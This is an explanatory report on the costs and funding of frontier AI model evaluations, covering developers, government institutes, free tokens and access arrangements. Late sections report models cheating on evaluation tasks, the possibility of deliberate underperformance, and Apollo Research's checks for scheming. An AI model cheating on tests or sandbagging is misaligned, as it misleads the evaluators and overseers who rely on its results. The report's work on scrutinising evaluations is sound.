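# Who pays for frontier model evaluations: developers, government institutes and independent evaluators

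## What an evaluation costs and who can pay for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at performance no more than a year behind the best. Developers are the companies that train and release these models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. It might test whether the model can break into a company's network, or whether a user can persuade it to help with a biological weapon. When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that describes its tests and reports many of the results.

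Developers evaluate their own models. OpenAI, for example, checked the behaviour of its model GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that drew on more than 54,000 internal tasks. Governments have also set up institutes to evaluate models, notably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Independent organisations, some nonprofits and some businesses, do similar work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the security firm's work with OpenAI to test the same model, which solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges in one suite, compared with 34 for an earlier model. The institutes and independent organisations are all third-party evaluators, a term for any organisation other than the developer that tests the developer's model, whoever pays.

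The organisation that runs a test is not necessarily the one that paid for it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations developed by governments, by contractors working with governments, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies themselves. A public institute may well run a test that a contractor helped to build, on a model that the developer supplies free of charge.

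### What $168 covers

A single number can capture little of what an evaluation costs, as AISI's newest test shows. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), dated 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to compromise without human help. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The medians for the older GPT-6 Astra were $429 and 42.6 hours. The fastest run by either model cost about $50.

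Those estimates cover model use for a single run. Twelve runs at about $168 come to roughly $2,000, and the 11 runs that GPT-6 Astra completed add about $4,700. Both totals are rough because they are based on median rather than mean costs. A third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, and those attempts also used tokens. Even with those included, the model bill for the whole exercise was probably in the thousands of dollars.

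AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Even if only one engineer had worked on it full time, a very conservative assumption, five months would cost about $95,000 at $119 an hour, the salary rate that *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used for expert researchers. That excludes any payment to SpecterOps and the time spent reading transcripts of what the models did. The $168 estimate of model use also leaves out OpenAI's work to make a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra available with its cyber safeguards switched off, which AISI tested between 10 and 13 November. The estimate doesn't show whether AISI paid for the tokens or OpenAI waived the charge.

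### The parts of the cost

Evaluators report the cost of model use more precisely than their other costs, because the provider's system meters it. Developers charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes. The totals vary widely. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a small study of six models playing a guessing game, cost $363. Testing nine models on *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks them to translate advanced mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, cost $125,606 over 3,069 runs. Unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8% of that cost, and more than half of the total was spent on tasks that at most one model could solve. Dropping those tasks would save money, but evaluators of frontier models most want to include tasks at the edge of what models can do.

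Using a model to grade results also costs money. One part of *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cost $10,000 for generating test transcripts and $33,200 for having models judge how realistic they were. Another part cost about $160,000, plus $32,000 for earlier versions and pilot runs that did not appear in the paper, so a budget that counts only published runs will be too low.

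Testing for a fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time, but evaluators of frontier models keep moving to harder tests. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, AISI found that tasks that would take a person longer also need more tokens before any model solves them. A token budget that was ample for last year's tasks can therefore run out before a model has had a fair chance at this year's. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running one well-known programming benchmark on some models has risen into the thousands of dollars, and it considers such costs prohibitive for independent and academic testers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one academic-style leaderboard of nine models on nine benchmarks at about $40,000. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of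 Intelligence*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, guessed that thorough and timely testing might take "on the order of millions of dollars per year".

Staff time is a second part of the cost, and in small projects it easily exceeds the first. The $363 guessing-game study cost less than one day of a researcher's time at commercial rates. Staff choose the tests, run them, read transcripts and write up the findings. They also lose time to problems they did not cause. Brundage and colleagues list software bugs that appear only after hours of running, very low limits on how fast an outsider may query a model, and model updates during a test that invalidate earlier results.

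Building the tests is a separate expense, which evaluators can in principle spread over many models. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of the eight research tasks in TasteVal took 30 hours to design and implement, or about 240 hours in all. How much reuse saves depends on how long a test stays hard. A model beat the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it, and the institute's chief executive said they had expected it to last a lot longer. AISI can still use the range to check whether other models reach the same level, but it will need a harder one to measure the next advance.

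Human experts can cost far more than everything above. They write questions, attack safeguards, and provide the baseline for judging a model's score. For TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers, at an average of $9,123 per attempt, including salary and computing. Claude Opus 5.5, the best-performing model, cost $282 per run. If each researcher made one attempt, the human baseline cost about $219,000, compared with about $12,000 for all 42 runs of Opus 5.5.

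Secure infrastructure includes isolated machines where a model can attempt an attack without reaching real systems. For evaluators who handle a developer's secrets, it also includes controlled rooms and company-issued computers.

The last part of the cost is the developer's staff time, which outsiders rarely see. Employees negotiate the contract, prepare a special version of the model, fix the connection when it breaks, answer questions, sit for interviews and check a draft report for confidential material. A third-party evaluation done without the developer's help avoids this cost but can test only what the public can use.

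The total is a plain sum:

C = M + S + B + H + I + D

where M is model use, S evaluator staff, B building the tests, H human experts, I secure infrastructure and D the developer's staff time. Each part has its own split among payers. If payer *p* bears a share *s* of each part, then that payer's burden is

C*ₚ* = *s*(M,*p*)·M + *s*(S,*p*)·S + *s*(B,*p*)·B + *s*(H,*p*)·H + *s*(I,*p*)·I + *s*(D,*p*)·D

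and for any one part the shares of all payers add up to 1. The payers may be the developer, taxpayers, philanthropic donors, or customers who buy the evaluator's other services. For a test that serves several models, B should be only the portion that belongs to this one.

### Cash, in-kind support and the price of a token

A funder can cover part of an evaluation's cost through in-kind support, which means providing access, credits, equipment or staff time instead of money. METR, for instance, acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens. Cash is more flexible, since an evaluator can spend it on salaries or on a rival developer's model. Free tokens from one developer can usually be used only on that developer's models.

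In-kind support is also hard to value. The list price of a token is what an ordinary customer pays. The supply cost is what the developer spends to produce it: wear on the chips, electricity, and the engineers who keep the service running. The list price also has to cover other expenses, such as training the model, and whatever profit the market allows. Outsiders can usually look up the list price but can only guess at the supply cost.

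Prices for the same volume of text differ a great deal between models. According to The Decoder, AISI put the cost of a cyber-range test of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese models. Some of that seventyfold spread must reflect differences in size and efficiency, and some may be profit margin, but the prices alone aren't enough to separate the two. The evaluator's own software also affects the cost. In preliminary work on TasteVal, a small software change cut one part of the bill about fivefold with no effect on the scores. The change made better use of caching, under which a provider charges less for text it has already processed.

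Supply cost can also misstate what a developer gives up by providing free tokens. A free token costs the developer little more than electricity if its chips would otherwise sit idle, but close to the list price if customers are waiting for capacity, because the token displaces a sale.

### Access that has no list price

Evaluators need some kinds of access that they cannot buy. Brundage and colleagues sort access into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and studies the outputs, much as a customer would. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), which developers often hide from users. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and its internal activity. A separate category, outside-the-box access, covers training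 data, source code, internal documents, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

The mix of costs changes with these levels of access. Black-box testing of a released model mostly means paying for tokens and the evaluator's own staff, so anybody with enough money can do it. Deeper access also requires security arrangements and a lot of the developer's staff time, and it exposes the developer to a possible leak, a risk that appears in no budget. Pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release, has no market price at any level, because the developer is the only possible supplier. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that outsiders often had only black-box access, and rarely if ever saw training data or model internals. They also noted that third-party evaluators generally work with a fraction of the computing, staff and specialised tools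 that developers have. Money could close much of this gap in resources, but it would not by itself get evaluators deeper access.

### A worked ledger

The figures below are invented. They are for a nonprofit evaluator that is funded by donations and has a policy against taking developers' money. It spends a few weeks testing an unreleased model, and the developer provides the tokens for free.

| Part of the cost | Total | Borne by the developer | Borne by the evaluator's donors |
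|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model use, at list price | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Evaluator staff | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Building the tests | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Human experts | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Secure infrastructure | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer's staff time | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Sum | $800,000 | $410,000 | $390,000 |

The evaluator can truthfully state that it received no payment from the developer, even though the developer bore 51% of the cost. If the tokens are instead valued at what the developer spent to supply them, say $90,000, the total for the same evaluation falls to $590,000 and the developer's share to $200,000, or 34%.

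The donated access costs the developer $90,000 but saves the evaluator $300,000. If the developer withdrew it, the evaluator would have to raise 77% more from its donors to run the same tests at list price, assuming the developer would still sell it access to an unreleased model.

Reports on real evaluations seldom give readers enough information to draw up such a table. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. Disclosure of access and resources, including computing, time and funding, averaged 0.35. Disclosure of how evaluators got the job and who paid them averaged 0.15. Only three reports, all by developers writing about their own models, scored above zero in that second category, while the reports from METR,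 AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, all scored zero.

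## Testing that developers run and pay for themselves

When a developer tests its own model, it pays the full cost, including tokens and secure machines. It doesn't have to negotiate access, and it is clear who paid. These internal evaluations make up most of the testing that developers describe when they release a model.

### How much published testing is internal

The most direct count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% (about 353) were internal. The other 166 or so were external, an average of slightly more than two per card.

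A small group of organisations supplies the external evaluations, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. Some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate, so developers' money supports, directly or indirectly, more than 68% of the mapped evaluations.

The rest of the funding comes mostly from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, which the study's abstract does not name. The abstract reports that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. Some clustering would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random, so a researcher would typically shuffle the links between them thousands of times and check how often a shuffled network is as concentrated as the real one. The result is unsurprising, because few foundations or agencies take an interest in frontier AI and their budgets differ enormously. Still, the loss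 of one large funder could weaken the outside testing of several developers' models at once.

The 68% figure is a share of evaluations, not of spending. A quick automated benchmark and a month of expert attacks on a model's safeguards may each count as one evaluation. Nobody outside the companies knows how the average costs of internal and external evaluations compare. If the average external evaluation cost a little over twice as much as the average internal one, total spending on each group would be equal. If internal evaluations cost three times as much as external ones, they would account for 86% of the spending.

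Developers also write the system cards, so they decide what enters the count. A company that lists ten parts of a test suite separately appears to do more testing than one that reports a single combined score.

Funders can be hard to trace even when an evaluator is fairly open. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, itemises only donations of $70,000 or more on its *support us* page. Academic funding often goes to individual researchers rather than projects, so the acknowledgements in a paper on AI evaluation may list a dozen sources of support for individual authors, some of them AI companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* acknowledges that a funding map can include only what people choose to disclose.

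### Who covers which subjects

System cards concentrate on what a model can do and whether it might cause serious harm. Developers have left much of the work on wider social effects to others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 mixed the two. The study looked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

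They scored each report on each subject from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

That gap probably overstates the difference in effort. The team searched for third-party papers by subject, so a paper on bias entered the dataset because it evaluated bias. A developer's report entered because the developer had released a model, and it scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a test was reported, not the quality of the test.

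The differences between developers are harder to explain away. These are the average scores of the reports that six of them released with their models, from a sample that the team drew from its data:

| Developer | Average | Sensitive content | Bias | Unequal performance | Privacy | Environment | Labour | Financial costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
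| Meta | 1.18 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Developers give sensitive content the most consistent attention. Interviewees linked this to reputation, since a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the company that sells it. By contrast, only 15 of the 186 release reports addressed the working conditions of data labellers and moderators.

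Reporting on environmental costs has fallen sharply. The average score dropped from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Companies evidently know how to report energy use, because several used to do it. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies would rather report nothing than look bad. The study also describes a decline in reporting on bias, but that decline is less steady. The average bias score rose to 1.09 in the last quarter covered, its highest since early 2023, but that quarter included only 11 models, so the mix of companies could explain the rise.

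Outsiders can fill some of these gaps at their own expense. For example, anyone with access to a released model can test it for bias. But outsiders cannot measure how much electricity a training run used or how much the data labellers earned, so they have nothing to check unless the developer discloses those figures.

Reuel and colleagues left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because those reports cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. The study therefore can't show whether developers report more or less thoroughly than outsiders on the most dangerous capabilities.

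### What developers spend

No frontier developer appears to have published how much it spends on evaluating its own models or how many employees do that work. Outside ratings do not provide these figures either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, none of which measures evaluation spending or staffing.

Part of the difficulty is that a developer may not have a separate figure for evaluation spending to publish. Engineers can use the same coding test to check whether a model could sabotage a codebase and whether the latest round of training worked. The same staff and chips serve both purposes, so an accountant could reasonably assign the cost to safety, research or product development. Still, companies in other industries routinely estimate shared costs, and a rough figure for staff and computing would be far more informative than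 none.

The index gives some idea of how uneven the effort is. In July 2026 its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a category that covers both internal and external testing. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. The panel worked from public documents and a company survey that xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy rather than too little testing.

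### The case for internal testing

The strongest argument for leaving much of the testing to developers is that their employees can study training data, unfinished versions of the model and the systems in which it runs. OpenAI, for instance, could use its own internal tasks in the simulation it ran to check GPT-6 Astra. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. This lack of access matters most for risks that arise before release, when a company's staff are already using the model.

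Internal teams also know how the model was built and which software quirks can spoil a result. Thurnherr and colleagues think developers could be a cost-effective choice for designing evaluations that require a lot of expertise and access, if someone keeps the conflict of interest in check.

Internal testing is also faster. A developer's own team can test a model several times during training and pass a worrying result to the engineers the same day. An outside evaluator first needs a contract, a security review and a version of the model stable enough to share.

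Running tests itself saves a developer some money, but not enough to settle the choice. If the developer in the invented ledger above ran the same tests with equally paid staff, it would save only the part of the $100,000 for liaison work that it no longer had to spend.

### The conflict of interest

A developer that tests its own model also profits from releasing it. The developer chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model and when to stop, and selects which results to publish. These choices can bias the published results even if nobody falsifies anything. A model that fails a hacking task might succeed with better tools or a larger token budget, but a team under deadline pressure has little reason to keep trying once the result is reassuring.

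Developers' own rules can make the problem worse. Many developers have safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, a model that crosses such a threshold triggers further requirements for safeguards and risk evaluation. These requirements can delay a release or make the product less useful, so the developer has a financial reason to prefer a result just below the threshold, even though it wants the highest possible scores on ordinary coding and science tests for marketing.

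Developers do have some reason to test well, because they want to know about dangers before their customers or the courts do. One of the company employees whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that firms evaluate partly to reduce their exposure to risk, and the attention to sensitive content supports this. Another interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." These accounts suggest that companies test decently where a failure would hurt them and much less well where the harm would fall on somebody else. This pattern is plausible, but ten interviews are too few to establish it. It is also unclear where catastrophic risks fit. A disaster could ruin the company responsible, but most of the damage would fall on other people, and a company can easily discount a low probability when a competitor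 is about to release a model.

A developer that wants to know about a problem may also not want to publish it. Reuel and colleagues found developers' reporting weak on subjects where a bad result could damage their reputation or invite regulation, and an interviewee from one company described being reluctant to draw attention to risks. A firm may therefore know about more faults in its model than it discloses in the system card.

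### When developers bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum has published an account of how its member firms use third-party assessments. The Forum holds that these assessments can complement internal testing but do not replace it. The account describes current and emerging practice and does not bind the members.

Outside assessors may first check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing whether those tests measure the right thing, or examining the reasoning that leads from the results to a claim of safety. Rerunning every test is expensive, so assessors more often repeat only those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. These include tests that a model narrowly passes, where the developer's conflict of interest is also strongest. Reviewing documents costs less but won't catch mistakes in how the developer ran the tests.

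Developers also invite outsiders to test a model with their own methods. METR has its own tasks for measuring how well models do AI research, and Apollo Research specialises in detecting whether a model schemes against its users or developers. Other specialists try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Such testing is a stronger check than confirmation because it doesn't rely on the developer's assumptions. Under the Forum's rather generous definition, however, the developer's own employees can do some of this work if they are independent enough of the teams that ran the original tests.

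Finally, developers use outsiders to fill gaps in their own expertise or staffing. A company may need a virologist for a few weeks but have no reason to employ one all year. The outsider then helps carry out the internal evaluation, often under a paid contract, and has no particular duty to challenge its conclusions. A mention of "external experts" in a system card could refer to this kind of help or to an independent test, and the two do not deserve equal weight.

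According to the Forum, outside assessment is most valuable when a model approaches or passes a threshold for dangerous capability, when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. These criteria are sensible, but the developer applies them, and it usually learns that a model is near a threshold from its own tests. If those tests are too weak, the developer may never see a reason to seek outside assessment.

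*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a few companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with privileges similar to an employee's, which would give outsiders some of the access that now gives internal teams an advantage. A legal duty goes further than a promise, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. Developers must do this whatever their own tests show, although they hire the auditor themselves.

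## Free tokens and model access from developers

Some outside evaluators refuse a developer's money but accept free use of its models. METR is the best-documented case. It is funded mainly by donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also names xAI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

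METR uses its tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that several developers give it continuing free access for research even when it isn't evaluating a particular model. This support is closer to a general subsidy for METR's work than to access provided for a single test.

### Keys, credits and rate limits

Compute credits are an allowance of model use that a company gives away. The developer sets up an account for the evaluator and either adds a balance to it or waives the bill. The evaluator's software sends text to the model and collects its answers through an API (application programming interface). Each request includes a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The developer's system checks which models the key can access, counts the tokens and deducts them from the credits.

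Two kinds of limit may apply. A spending limit stops the account once its use reaches a set sum. A rate limit caps the tokens or requests per minute, however much credit remains. A rate limit therefore also implies a maximum bill:

maximum spend per week = *r* × *p* × 10,080

where *r* is the limit in millions of tokens per minute, *p* is the average price per million tokens, and 10,080 is the number of minutes in a week. With an invented limit of 4 million tokens per minute and a price of $5 per million, an account running flat out would use about $200,000 a week.

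METR has general access keys for public models and more closely guarded ones for unreleased models, hidden reasoning, and models without their usual safeguards. Only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can query an unreleased model or see its outputs.

Testing through an API also gives the developer the evaluator's test questions in plain text. A developer that keeps them could train a later model on them, deliberately or by accident. Some accounts have a zero data retention setting, under which the provider agrees not to store the text, but the evaluator has to trust that it works.

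AVERI and Google tried a stronger protection in the summer of 2026. AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment designed to hide AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. MINT Research reports that the extra computing comes to less than 5%, and that legal agreements and code review were the larger expense. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of the code and Google's own services helped to verify the enclave. AVERI took no compensation for the work.

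### What one key could draw

In March 2026 a thief stole one of METR's API keys for public models and used it for three weeks. In a security post that August, METR (2026) valued the credits the thief used at about $600,000. A developer that METR did not name had provided them for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out that this figure is the credits' commercial value, not money METR lost.

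The arithmetic is short:

$600,000 ÷ 3 weeks = $200,000 a week

$200,000 × 52 weeks = $10.4 million a year

So a single key could draw about $10 million worth of tokens a year at list price, though METR's normal use could be far lower. METR partly blamed its slow detection of the theft on its staff being used to tests that consume large volumes of tokens. They were also used to spurious rate-limit errors when they tested unreleased models. An extra $200,000 a week evidently didn't stand out immediately, which suggests that METR's ordinary use is substantial, but this isn't enough to estimate a figure.

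METR also said it had "no natural token spend ceiling" because it was not paying for the tokens. A paying customer would probably have noticed the bill or run out of money. At the time, METR also could not set a spending limit on keys of this kind. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

The developer paid whatever it cost to supply the tokens. If that was 30% of their list price, as in the invented ledger above, the developer spent $180,000.

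### Programmes for outside researchers

Most researchers who apply for free credits get far less. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on responsible deployment, reducing risks, and effects on society, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants need an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or they can apply as a nonprofit that does research. They must also live in a country where OpenAI sells API access. OpenAI encourages early-career researchers to apply and is especially interested in applicants with little financial support.

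The credits last 12 months and work only on publicly available models. Researchers who change institutions cannot take the credits with them, and those who need more must apply again. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and expects to deliver grants four to six weeks later. Someone who applies just after a review could wait more than four months, and a successor to the model they wanted to study may be out by then.

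A thousand dollars would cover the $363 guessing-game study described earlier, or five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's cyber range at the median cost. It would cover less than 1% of the cost of AutoformBench. The thief who used METR's credits spent that amount about every 50 minutes.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the External Researcher Access Program. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given some safety and societal-impacts researchers special access since 2022, before Claude was on sale. Anthropic says the current programme provides free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment. The programme excludes non-public and experimental models.

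Developers are more generous to people who use their models for purposes other than testing. Anthropic's AI for Science program, aimed mostly at biology, offered up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for 100,000 academics through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists computer science among the eligible fields, so some evaluators may qualify. But the offer is a ChatGPT subscription, and an automated evaluation that sends thousands of prompts normally needs the API.

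Start-ups get the largest credits. The Decoder reports that AI companies have offered credits worth $500,000 each to firms backed by Y Combinator, a programme that invests in young companies. That is 500 times the $1,000 maximum OpenAI gives a researcher. Much of the difference is probably because a start-up may become a large paying customer, but developers that give credits on this scale could afford to give evaluators more.

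### What special access adds

A standard grant covers what an ordinary customer could buy, but METR gets more when it works with a developer on an evaluation. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought, all through the API. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and supplied a guide to setting up its coding software. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

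Access to a version without safeguards matters because evaluators learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses a request. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and an attacker may later find a way past the refusal. Testing before release lets the developer act on a bad result while it still controls who can use the model.

Models sometimes cheat on tests, and they could in principle do badly on purpose to appear less dangerous. Access to a model's hidden reasoning helps evaluators check for both. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating.

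Cheating can greatly change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if it discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these numbers robust. An evaluator that missed the cheating could have reported a time horizon more than 20 times too long, and extra tokens would not have fixed the mistake.

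METR also relies on what the developer tells it. METR said its 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on test results, reasoning traces, and OpenAI's assertions about how it had trained the model and what abilities it expected the model to have.

The newest arrangements go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving the employee-like access the company promised the month before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team of six company equipment and workspace. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, so it still has to pay the team from its own funds, while Anthropic covers many of the team's other costs.

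OpenAI agreed to a pilot with Apollo Research in November. The terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include unreleased models, training checkpoints (models saved partway through training), relevant training data, and the tools and computing needed for independent tests. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreement but thought it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

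### How access ends

Some free access ends on a set date. OpenAI's research credits expire after a year, and Apollo's pilot lasts four months. Access to an unreleased model may last only days; AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four. METR's research access has continued between evaluations, which makes it more useful but also easier to become dependent on.

A developer can also end access early by switching off a key, or lower the rate limit until a large test becomes impractical. It can let a grant lapse or not offer the next model. Contracts may restrict some of this, but few are public.

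Researchers on standard grants also risk having their accounts suspended, because credits don't exempt them from a developer's rules. OpenAI tells grant holders that its usage policies still apply to them, and it directs anyone whose account it has wrongly suspended to an appeals process. This is a particular problem for people who study safeguards, since a serious attempt to break a safeguard looks a lot like misuse. METR avoids part of this problem when a developer gives it a version of the model with the safeguards turned off.

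Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems right as a description of who holds the power. Illinois's audit requirement, which doesn't start until January 2028, won't change that power much, because a company could obey the law and still stop giving METR tokens.

If a developer withdraws its support, an evaluator can buy tokens for a public model, but it can't buy special access. By September 2026, METR had listed 15 reports on its model evaluations, and it had produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download.

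### Whether government institutes pay

It is unclear whether AISI and CAISI pay for the models they test. AISI publishes cost estimates in dollars, but it could calculate these from list prices whether or not developers charge it.

If developers waive the charge for tokens, they pay part of the cost of government testing, and the institutes' budgets understate that cost. If the institutes pay, some of the taxpayers' money goes to the companies whose models are being tested. For the Zero Energy exercise, OpenAI's special version of the model probably mattered far more than the bill for tokens. A larger programme of repeated tests could cost much more.

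### Why the support is hard to see

Published accounts can easily leave out free tokens because no money changes hands. METR names its donors and the companies that have given it tokens, but not the value of what each one gave. Its account of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation describes the kinds of access but gives no token allowance or dollar figure. The $600,000 figure became public only because METR reported the theft.

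Confidentiality also hides some details of these arrangements. In February 2026, METR (2026) described a policy that sorts information, including non-public access, relationships with developers and funding, into six levels of secrecy. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and they avoid naming its developer even among colleagues who already know. The policy also discourages them from confirming that METR lacks access to something, because such denials can help people work out by elimination what it does have.

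There are good reasons for these confidentiality rules. A careless remark could disclose a release date or help a competitor, and a developer would hesitate to share models with an evaluator that leaked. But the rules can also hide cuts in support, so outsiders might never find out if a company halved METR's free tokens after a critical report.

### The savings and the leverage

Free access lets a small organisation run tests it otherwise could not afford. TasteVal uses a rate of $119 an hour for researchers, which comes to about $238,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. At that rate, each $1 million of free tokens leaves an evaluator enough cash to employ about four more researchers for a year. That matters to METR, which Barnes says is constrained mainly by hiring and has to compete with developers' pay.

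Free tokens are safer than cash in one respect, because METR cannot pay salaries with them and its employees therefore don't profit directly from a developer's generosity. This helps explain why METR turns down even small donations from frontier companies' employees but accepts credits from the companies themselves, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A developer can influence an evaluator without threatening it, because an evaluator that will need more of the company's tokens has a reason to avoid a quarrel. Barnes includes free access in a list of METR's conflicting incentives, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relationships with companies affected how METR designed the exercise. Neither statement shows that free tokens have changed a finding.

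Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR would be operationally dependent on a developer if losing its free tokens forced METR to abandon, say, half its research, but the tokens would only be a convenience if METR could buy what it needed. Outsiders can't judge how dependent METR is without knowing how many tokens it uses and how much cash it could spare. METR could publish yearly token totals for each company without revealing which unreleased models it had tested.

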